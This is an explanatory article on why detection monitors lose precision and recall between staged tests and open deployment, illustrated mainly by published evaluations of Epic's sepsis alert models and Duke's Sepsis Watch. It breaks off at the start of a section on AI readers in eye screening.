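# Why safety monitors that pass staged tests do worse in open deployment

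## What a monitor's test score does and does not say about deployment

A safety monitor is a person or automatic system that watches another system or a stream of cases and flags suspected harmful events. Examples include hospital software that scans vital signs for early sepsis, an airport baggage screener, and a classifier that flags chatbot requests for help with a weapon. The events are usually rare, and a person usually has to respond to each alarm.

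In a staged test, developers try a monitor on cases collected, selected or constructed for the purpose before it goes into service. In open deployment, the monitor runs on ordinary traffic that nobody selected. Many monitors score well in staged tests and then miss more events, or raise far more false alarms, in open deployment. Part of that gap is arithmetic and would appear even if the monitor worked equally well in both settings. The rest has several causes, which published scores tend not to separate.

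### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a monitor examines a million cases, of which 100 are real events. It catches 90 of them and raises an alarm on 1% of the harmless cases.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real event | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless case | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate (prevalence in medicine) is the share of all cases in which the harmful event is present, here 1 in 10,000. Recall (sensitivity in medicine) is the share of real events that the monitor flags, here 90 out of 100. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, which is 99%. Precision (positive predictive value in medicine) is the share of alarms that are real events, here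 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%.

The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. In the table, the false-alarm rate is 1%, but more than 99% of the alarms are false.

Most automatic monitors score each case and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real events but also flags more harmless cases. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate across all thresholds, and the AUC is the area under that curve. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen real event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect ranking.

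### Why rare events ruin precision

Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate, and pick a case at random. The chance that it is a real event and sets off the alarm is b × r. The chance that it is harmless and sets off the alarm anyway is (1 − b) × f. An alarm can come about in no other way, so

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. In a staged test where half the cases are real events, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate has a precision of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.005), or about 99%. On traffic with 1 real event in 10,000, the same monitor's precision is 0.9%, as the table shows. An alarm multiplies the odds of a real event by recall divided by false-alarm rate (r / f), which is 90 here. In the staged test, the odds start even and rise to 90 to 1 in favour, while on the traffic they start at 1 to 9,999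 and rise only to about 1 to 111.

For precision to reach 50% at that base rate, there must be no more false alarms than true ones. That allows 90 false alarms in 999,900 harmless cases, a rate of about 0.009%, which is less than a hundredth of the 1% that looked good in the test. Better recall would hardly help, because even a monitor that caught all 100 events would have a precision of only about 1% if its false-alarm rate stayed at 1%.

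The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore the base rate when reading a test result. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each of which touches ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. A detector with perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. Cutting recall to 70% would lower precision only to 58%. With perfect recall but a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2%, and he thought nobody would care about the alarms. He concluded that such systems are limited more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise intrusions. Several of the detectors whose published results he compared had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand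 times too high for his scenario. He acknowledged that the base rate was his own assumption, because hard figures on real intrusions were difficult to get. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the fallacy was still in effect and that the field had no clear understanding of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

A high AUC is weak evidence that a monitor will work well when real events are rare. The AUC compares one real event with one harmless case at a time, so it doesn't depend on the base rate. It also averages over every possible threshold, but when 1 case in 10,000 is a real event, the only useful thresholds have a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.01% or less. That part of the ROC curve can contribute at most 0.0001 to the total area. Two monitors could both have an AUC of 0.99 and differ a hundredfold in the number of false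 alarms they raise at 90% recall.

### What a small test can establish

A staged test with no false alarms can show that a monitor's false-alarm rate is as low as 0.009% only if the test contained enough harmless cases. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained to surgeons a rule of thumb for such results, the "rule of three", crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If an event never occurs in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. The rule follows from the chance of seeing no events in n cases, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if each case has probability p of producing one. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, and for n above 30 or so that value is close to 3/n.

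Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The data were still compatible with a risk of up to 0.4% in the most reassuring series and up to 12% in the least reassuring.

The rule applies to both a monitor's misses and its false alarms. A test in which the monitor catches all of 30 staged events is compatible with a miss rate of nearly 10%. A test with no false alarms in 1,000 harmless cases is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. If 1 case in 10,000 is a real event and the monitor catches 90% of them, that rate means a precision of about 3%. The developers would need about 33,000 harmless cases without a false alarm to lower the upper bound on the false-alarm rate to 0.009%.

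The bound is a worst case and a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious upper limits can backfire when someone uses them in later decisions, and recommends using everything already known about how often the event is likely to occur. The n cases also have to resemble the ones the monitor will meet, since even thirty thousand routine cases establish very little about difficult ones. This condition matters more for monitors than for surgeons.

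### Clear-cut test cases

So far we have assumed that a monitor's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same wherever it is used. Textbooks encourage this assumption. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (2021), for example, treats both as stable for practical purposes and mentions only briefly that they can vary with prevalence.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives good reason to doubt that a test's accuracy carries over from one population to another. Most diseases range from clearly absent to clearly present, and a test with some measurement error mostly misclassifies people near the dividing line. Its performance therefore depends on how many such people the sample contains. In the paper's simulations, a test applied to a population in which 20% had the disease reached 85% recall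 with a 5% false-alarm rate. In another population with the same disease rate but fewer people near the line, it reached 98% recall with a 1% false-alarm rate.

Investigators unintentionally create the easier kind of population when they recruit sick people in one place and healthy people in another. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes the result as the "sickest of the sick" against the "healthiest of the healthy". It cites a review of 184 accuracy studies in which designs of this type overstated performance about threefold. It also compares studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. One study that enrolled every eligible patient in turn found 70% recall, while others that recruited differently reported 100%. The problem is usually called spectrum bias, although Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because they think a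 test's performance inherently varies between groups of people.

Plugging the deployment base rate into Bayes' formula therefore corrects only part of the error. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a made-up example of a test for bacterial infection that has 97% recall and a 3% false-alarm rate when measured on ear, nose and throat patients and on controls from an orthopaedic clinic. With a base rate of 10% in general practice, the formula gives a precision of 78%. But in the general population the same test has 72% recall and an 8% false-alarm rate, so precision falls to 50%.

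When a test moves from a high-risk group to a lower-risk one, their simulations typically show recall falling, but the false-alarm rate falls too, because more of the healthy people are far from the test's threshold. This helps only a little with very rare events, where the false-alarm rate may need to fall a hundredfold.

### How test and use come apart

Spectrum bias is present from the first day of use, but other differences develop as conditions change. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the cases on which developers built or tested a monitor and the cases it processes in use. It is called drift when it develops over time after deployment. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists more than a dozen causes in medicine. For monitors in general, it helps to separate five causes: changed inputs,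 a changed base rate, a changed meaning of the event, people or systems that adapt to the monitor, and interventions that alter the outcomes later used as labels.

Inputs can change while the events to be detected stay the same. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that looked for hip fractures in X-rays and had an AUC of 0.78 on held-out images. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fractures only with non-fractures from patients of similar age, weight and history, and to 0.52 when they also matched the images on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. The model had apparently learned a good deal about how hospitals scan people who are likely to have fractures, and a new scanner could make that knowledge useless. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer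 Imaging* (2026) cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, which found that 81% were less accurate on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 of AUC.

It can be hard to tell which change in the inputs caused a drop in performance. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys that its developers ran in silent mode, on live cases while nobody acted on its output. Performance dropped steeply. The live patients were younger than those in the training data (35 weeks on average, against 61), more of the obstructions were on the right side, and the images looked different even after the same processing. Giving the model the patient's age and the side of the kidney improved the AUC only slightly.

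The base rate can change even if individual cases look the same. For a disease, it differs between a specialist clinic and a general practice, and between winter and summer. If the events in the table became ten times rarer, precision would drop from 0.9% to 0.09%, while recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

The definition of the event a monitor should detect can also vary, and experts can disagree about whether the event is present. Hospitals use competing definitions of sepsis, and Finlayson and colleagues note that a change in what insurers pay for the diagnosis has measurably increased the number of recorded cases. Van Calster and colleagues report that seven radiologists who labelled the same 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia agreed unanimously on only 52, so a monitor's recall on those X-rays depends on whose labels count as the truth. The next section examines the Epic Sepsis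 Model, a hospital alert whose history includes both problems like these and changed inputs.

People also adapt. Axelsson pointed out that once a detector is on the market, its attack signatures cannot stay secret, and capable intruders will vary their methods to evade it. He added that an attacker can gradually train a self-learning detector to treat illicit activity as normal. In a large evaluation by the US defence research agency DARPA, which inserted attacks into simulated network traffic, recall fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. False alarms did not rise correspondingly, and Axelsson suspected this was because the harmless background traffic, unlike the attacks, had stayed the same between training and test. People can also adapt without hostile intent. Finlayson and colleagues mention radiologists who relied too much on a computer aid for mammograms and became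 worse at spotting disease themselves.

One of the five arises when a monitor works, because treatment prevents some of the events it correctly predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a victim of its own success. Suppose 80 patients on a ward are heading for septic shock, and the monitor flags 60 of them along with 40 who are in no danger. Its recall is 75% and its precision is 60%. Doctors treat everyone flagged and prevent shock in 40 of the 60. The records now show 40 cases of shock, 20 flagged and 20 not. Scoring the monitor against those records gives a recall of 50% and a precision of 20%.

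Acting on a model's predictions can also make them come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Doctors therefore withhold a form of life support, the patients die, and the deaths appear to confirm the model. The paper concludes that worse discrimination after deployment may be a sign of benefit, and that steady accuracy can conceal harm. A silent-mode run avoids this problem because nobody acts on the output, although ordinary treatment still affects the outcomes.

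### Three things that pass for degradation

When a hospital or a company finds that a monitor "has degraded", it may have observed any of three different things.

The monitor may really discriminate worse, catching fewer events at the same false-alarm rate. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, while nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The AUC was 0.02 to 0.07 lower after the first six months of use than at validation. Base rates barely changed, so rarer events cannot explain the drop. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, began to decline before the AUC did, and its decline correlated more closely with missing and late input data than with changes in the patients. These are correlations from four anonymised systems at a single organisation, but the pattern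 is plausible.

A model's AUC can fall on new data because the new cases are harder to rank, even if the model has not become worse at ranking the original ones. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models of heart-disease risk whose median AUC dropped from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the two sets of patients removed about a third of the drop, probably because the patients in the new data were more alike and therefore harder to rank. The lower AUC still matters to anyone who must use the models on such patients.

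In other cases only precision falls, because events are rarer. Recall and the false-alarm rate hold steady, so retraining the monitor to restore its old accuracy would be pointless. A stricter threshold might help, though it would lower recall, and so might a second check on each alarm. A related case is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery. Over a decade of operations in Britain and Ireland, its AUC showed no systematic decline, but actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. An alarm set at a fixed level of predicted risk would probably have gone off increasingly often even as deaths became rarer. The remedy in this case is to recalibrate the scores.

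Finally, the event may be counted differently. A broader definition of sepsis turns some false alarms into true ones and some quiet cases into misses, with no change in the monitor's output. The unit of counting matters just as much. Axelsson raised this problem but left it open, treating every ten log records as one event. If a hospital monitor scores each patient once an hour and raises a false alarm on 1% of its scores, 63% of patients without the condition would set off at least one alarm over a 100-hour stay, assuming independent errors. Errors on the same patient tend to cluster, so the true share would be lower, but still far above 1%. The developer could therefore correctly report a false-alarm rate of 1% per score while the ward correctly complains that the alarm goes off for half its patients without the condition.

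## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses, and no single test is enough to diagnose it. Many hospitals therefore run software that scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score gets high. The Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used of these monitors, comes with the electronic health record software that Epic Systems sells to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. Published estimates of its recall run from 15% to 86%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers counted.

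### How Epic built the model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model, which Epic has since replaced, estimates the probability that a patient will develop sepsis as a score from 0 to 100. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists its inputs as demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability and uses a penalty during fitting to keep the weights small. Hospitals typically recalculate the score about every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

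Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

To fit the model, Epic had to decide which of those patients had developed sepsis and when. It used hospital billing codes for the diagnosis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or billed for therefore counted as not having it.

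### The Michigan validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients counted as septic if their records met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if they had a diagnosis code for sepsis plus two signs of inflammation and one failing organ within six hours. By this standard, 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%, involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63.

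With a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts on 6,971 patients (18% of the total) and missed 1,709 patients who had sepsis. The other entries in the table can be found by subtraction.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Alerts flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a recall of 33%. Of the 6,971 patients flagged, those 843 made up 12% (the precision), so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The false-alarm rate, the share of patients without sepsis who were flagged, was 17%. This is about half the recall, so an alert only about doubled the odds that a patient had sepsis.

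An AUC of 0.63 means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would score the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time. Several news reports, including the university's own, misreported this as the share of patients the model classified correctly. At this threshold, that share was 80%, as the table shows. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have been correct for 93% of patients, the share who did not have sepsis.

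Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. About 1 in 38 of all patients with alerts therefore had sepsis that staff had been slow to treat. The alerts also took up clinicians' attention. Anand Habib, a physician who wrote a commentary on the study, described a patient with lung disease whom the system flagged for possible sepsis two or three times a day (MedCity News, *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find*, 2021).

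### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration. In a statement that Jercich quoted in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients. It said attending physicians and nurses would need a higher threshold, and that every hospital has to tune the model before using it. Epic added that in live use the model would probably have identified the 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

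The point about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have lowered recall below 33%, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan's operations committee had also chosen a threshold of 6 for the hospital's live alerts.

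The dispute over definitions is more serious. Andrew Wong, the first author of the Michigan study, told MedCity News that billing codes are notoriously inaccurate and that Epic had in effect trained its model to identify patients who would be billed for sepsis. His co-author Karandeep Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition, onset and timing of sepsis. Both AUCs may well be correct. Epic measured how well the score predicted sepsis that doctors recognised. The Michigan team measured how well it predicted sepsis that met clinical criteria, which is presumably what a hospital buying an early warning system wants to know.

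### Results from Colorado, South Carolina and Texas

Epic also pointed to the more favourable study by Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for the company. They had evaluated the model at five Colorado hospitals in 2017, using a score threshold of 5 and diagnosis codes to identify sepsis. The AUC was 0.73, with 66% recall and 44% precision, and the model did better than the hospitals' existing early warning score. But the model's score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for a first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Bennett and colleagues suggest that some of the delay may be because the model didn't run in the emergency departments.

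*Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023) reported the best figures for the first version. The study covered 11,512 inpatient encounters at a 746-bed trauma centre run by Prisma Health in Greenville, South Carolina, and also relied on diagnosis codes. It found an AUC of 0.83 and, at a threshold of 5 chosen from the ROC curve, 86% recall and 34% precision.

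Some of the worst figures come from two county emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 encounters there in 2023. It used Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ failure. The alert appeared when a clinician opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6. The abstract gives 14.7% recall and 7.6% precision, but these figures count an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours. Over the whole hospital stay, 2,253 of the 7,183 patients with an alert had sepsis, as did 3,180 patients without one, which gives 41% recall and 31% precision.

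The six-hour calculation applies its time limit inconsistently. It counts 1,703 patients who had both an alert and sepsis as false alarms because the timing was wrong, yet it counts all 3,180 septic patients without an alert as misses, regardless of when their sepsis began. The whole-stay figures overstate the alerts' performance because half of the 2,253 alerts came after sepsis had started. If only the other half count as detections, recall is 21% and precision is 16%. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the paper gives the number of patients who developed sepsis within six hours after an alert as 550 in one place and 1,126 in another.

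| Hospitals | Definition of sepsis | Threshold | Base rate | False-alarm rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Diagnosis codes | 5 | 18% | 19% | 66% | 44% |
| Greenville | Diagnosis codes | 5 | 10% | 19% | 86% | 34% |
| Michigan | Clinical criteria | 6 | 7% | 17% | 33% | 12% |
| Houston, whole stay | Sepsis-3 | 6 | 3.7% | 3.5% | 41% | 31% |
| Houston, six hours | Sepsis-3 | 6 | 2.6% | 4.7% | 15% | 8% |

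### Alerts that follow the doctor's suspicion

Hospital records include doctors' actions, such as ordering a blood culture or starting antibiotics, as well as the patient's physiology. The first version of the model used medications and procedures as inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call it label leakage when information about the answer reaches a model through its inputs. The model then looks accurate without giving the staff any new information.

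Kamran and colleagues looked for leakage in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They calculated the model's accuracy using its highest score in each stay up to a cut-off point, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs.

| Scores counted | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
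| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A sign of treatment here means an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the septic hospitalisations, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. When the researchers used only scores from before the first order, the model did no better than guessing. Blood cultures had the largest effect. The AUC was 0.53 when only scores from before the culture order were used, compared with 0.61 for scores from before the fluids order.

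Leakage probably explains only part of the fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47, because any model has less data early in a stay. To check this, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. So perhaps 0.09 of the original model's 0.15 drop comes from having less data early in the stay, and the remaining 0.06 from its reliance on clinicians.

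Using each patient's highest score may also help explain why the AUC was slightly below 0.5. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, and those who were never treated could reach a high score at any point in their stay. Septic patients often had only a few hours before the first order.

The model was still a poor early warning system, because its score offered almost no help before a doctor suspected sepsis. The late alerts in Colorado and Houston are consistent with this.

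An alert could still speed up treatment after a blood culture or lactate order, since the order reflects only a suspicion of sepsis. But the AUC was just 0.55 even when Kamran and colleagues ignored these orders and removed only the scores that followed antibiotics or fluids.

### Where the spread comes from

The threshold explains less of the disagreement than Epic implied in its reply. Recall was 66% in Colorado, 86% in Greenville and 33% in Michigan, but the false-alarm rate was between 17% and 19% in all three. Changing a threshold moves recall and the false-alarm rate in the same direction, so it can't produce such large differences in recall while the false-alarm rate stays nearly the same.

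The counting window matters much more. In Michigan, with the same model, hospital and threshold, recall was 79% when counting scores up to discharge and 38% when counting only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria. In Houston, recall was 41% over the whole stay and 15% within six hours.

The base rates also differed, because they depend on the definition of sepsis and which patients the researchers include. With Michigan's base rate and the same recall and false-alarm rate, the alerts in the Colorado hospitals would have had a precision of 20% instead of 44%.

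Differences in the window and the base rate can explain most of the gap between the Greenville and Michigan results. With scores counted up to discharge, the Michigan figures give a recall of 79% and imply a false-alarm rate of about 21%. At Greenville's base rate, those two rates would give a precision of 30%, close to the 34% that Cull and colleagues found. The model could therefore have behaved almost identically in both places, even though one paper was damning and the other encouraging. This doesn't prove that Cull and colleagues counted alerts from after treatment began.

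In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the definition by applying several definitions to the same scores. The scores came from the second version of Epic's model, run on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition that the US government uses for hospital quality reporting, and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. The number of septic encounters ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. At the thresholds that best balanced recall against false alarms, precision was 11% under Sepsis-3 and 6% to 7% under the others. The choice of definition can therefore nearly double precision, but the largest AUC difference between definitions, 0.09, is smaller than the gap of 0.20 between Michigan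 and Greenville.

Some of the variation is real. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's first version performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. This looks like the spectrum effect, since very ill patients without sepsis have many of the same abnormal readings as patients with it.

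### Whether the alerts saved lives

Cull and colleagues measured deaths as well as accuracy. At first the model ran in the background without alerting anyone, and then the hospital switched the alerts on. Among patients who scored 5 or more and had not yet received suitable antibiotics, mortality fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a sepsis-related death were 44% lower (95% confidence interval: 20% to 61% lower).

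A before-and-after comparison at one hospital is weak evidence for such a large effect, and the paper describes the result as hypothesis-generating. Dutta and colleagues point out that the study relied on billing codes and that a quality-improvement campaign tends to make staff notice milder cases. If doctors start recording those cases as sepsis, deaths per recorded case fall even if every patient gets the same treatment as before. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics when a hospital used Epic's model.

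The finding could still be right. A meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, pooled 18 studies of various alert systems and found a 19% lower risk of death after hospitals introduced them. Even a mediocre predictor might help if it makes nurses check on patients more often. The benefit would then come from the extra attention, and a simpler prompt might work as well.

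### The alert surge of early 2020

In April 2020, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses complained that there were too many. It had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether alert volumes had risen. They compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after it, using an alert threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

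The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Part of this increase came from having fewer inpatients. After hospitals cancelled elective operations, the number of inpatients across the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%, from about 953 a day to 1,363, and two weeks later it had passed 1,500.

This is a clear case of drift in the inputs, since the model's developers had trained it years before COVID-19 existed. It is less clear whether the model became less accurate. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and many of the additional patients were severely ill with an infection. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model discriminated about equally well in patients with COVID-19 and in those without it, despite the large difference in alerts. The nurses' complaint was reasonable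 even if every additional alert was correct, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections and had fewer staff to spare.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. Epic used the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis to train it, instead of billing codes, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. The company reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

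These adoption figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the largest evaluation of the new version so far. It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio, immediately after each had switched over. All four had retrained the model locally, and the old version kept running silently on the same patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At 60% recall, its precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. This time, the AUCs in hospitals were broadly in line with Epic's internal tests, which had given 0.83 to 0.86.

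The new version also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers discarded every score recorded after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell by only about 0.02, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the health system.

The study's 60% recall, however, excludes patients who became septic in the first hour, when Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores if a blood count isn't available yet. These cases made up 30% of septic encounters at Michigan. If they count as misses, recall there falls from 60% to 42%.

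A hospital also can't copy another hospital's settings. The threshold that produced 60% recall was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A higher AUC doesn't guarantee better alerts either. MetroHealth in Ohio had the highest AUC, 0.92, but its precision was 20%. Precision was 26% in Oregon, where the AUC was 0.85 and sepsis was more than three times as common.

Because the alerts were live, they could have biased the results. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders to help identify sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring. The silent test by Dutta and colleagues is more reassuring because no clinician saw the scores. The model stayed the same throughout the nearly six-month study, and its AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 with no detectable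 drift. Dutta and colleagues also cite a 2025 evaluation by Currey and Tarabichi in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital, where the new version reached 0.90 and the old one 0.77.

These AUCs are high largely because the data include many patients who were at little risk of sepsis. In the Massachusetts data, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted, and almost none of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75. That figure is more relevant to ward doctors, who treat only admitted patients. The same effect may partly explain the differences between the four health systems, since the two with the highest AUCs also had the shortest stays, with a median of about five hours.

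Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not degrade significantly when they used only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. Their results support this for blood cultures and antibiotics. But under Sepsis-3, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The 0.75 is still far above the 0.47 that Kamran and colleagues found for the old version.

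False alarms remain the main problem. At the balanced threshold in Massachusetts, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, and nearly nine out of ten alerts were false. No threshold brought precision above 50%.

Performance is lower still when each score is evaluated separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of evaluating scores from 31,951 hospitalisations. Using each patient's highest score before onset gave an AUC of 0.86 and precision of 14.5%. Treating every score as a separate prediction gave an AUC of 0.62 and precision of 4%. The patient-level figures are appropriate if an alert puts someone on a watch list for the rest of the stay, but the lower figures are closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert as it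 arrives. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces the workload but, as Wong, Currey and colleagues note, doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Unlike Epic's model, a commercial product for hundreds of hospitals, Sepsis Watch began as a local project at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. Clinicians and data scientists there designed the model and the procedure for responding to it together. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, the team trained a deep-learning model on 42,000 inpatient encounters to predict whether a patient would meet Duke's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. The inputs resemble Epic's and include medications. Under Duke's definition, more than 20% of adults admitted through the emergency department develop sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found about half that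 rate for such patients in Massachusetts, using the Sepsis-3 definition.

Sepsis Watch performed well outside the hospital whose patients and sepsis definition it was designed around. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it at Summa Health, a community health system with a different population. The data covered 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments, according to the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at every site. The team, which included people who had worked on Sepsis Watch at Duke, concluded that the model was robust and portable.

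The ranking carried over, but most alerts would still be false at many thresholds. Valan and colleagues report an area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, of between 0.18 and 0.25. Epic's second version scored 0.24 on the same measure in Massachusetts under Sepsis-3. The comparison is loose because the measure depends on the base rate, but with either model a typical alert is much more likely to be false than true.

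## AI readers in eye and breast screening

Screening programmes examine people who have no symptoms, so most of the images are normal. In a US study of 429,345 screening mammograms, about 1 in 180 was followed by a breast cancer diagnosis within a year. An AI reader in such a programme is a monitor that flags suspicious images for a specialist. Everyone gets the same examination, so the images reveal little about what a doctor suspected, unlike the hospital records used for the Epic Sepsis Model. AI readers have nevertheless had both a disappointment and a success in each type of screening.

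### Google's eye reader in Thai clinics

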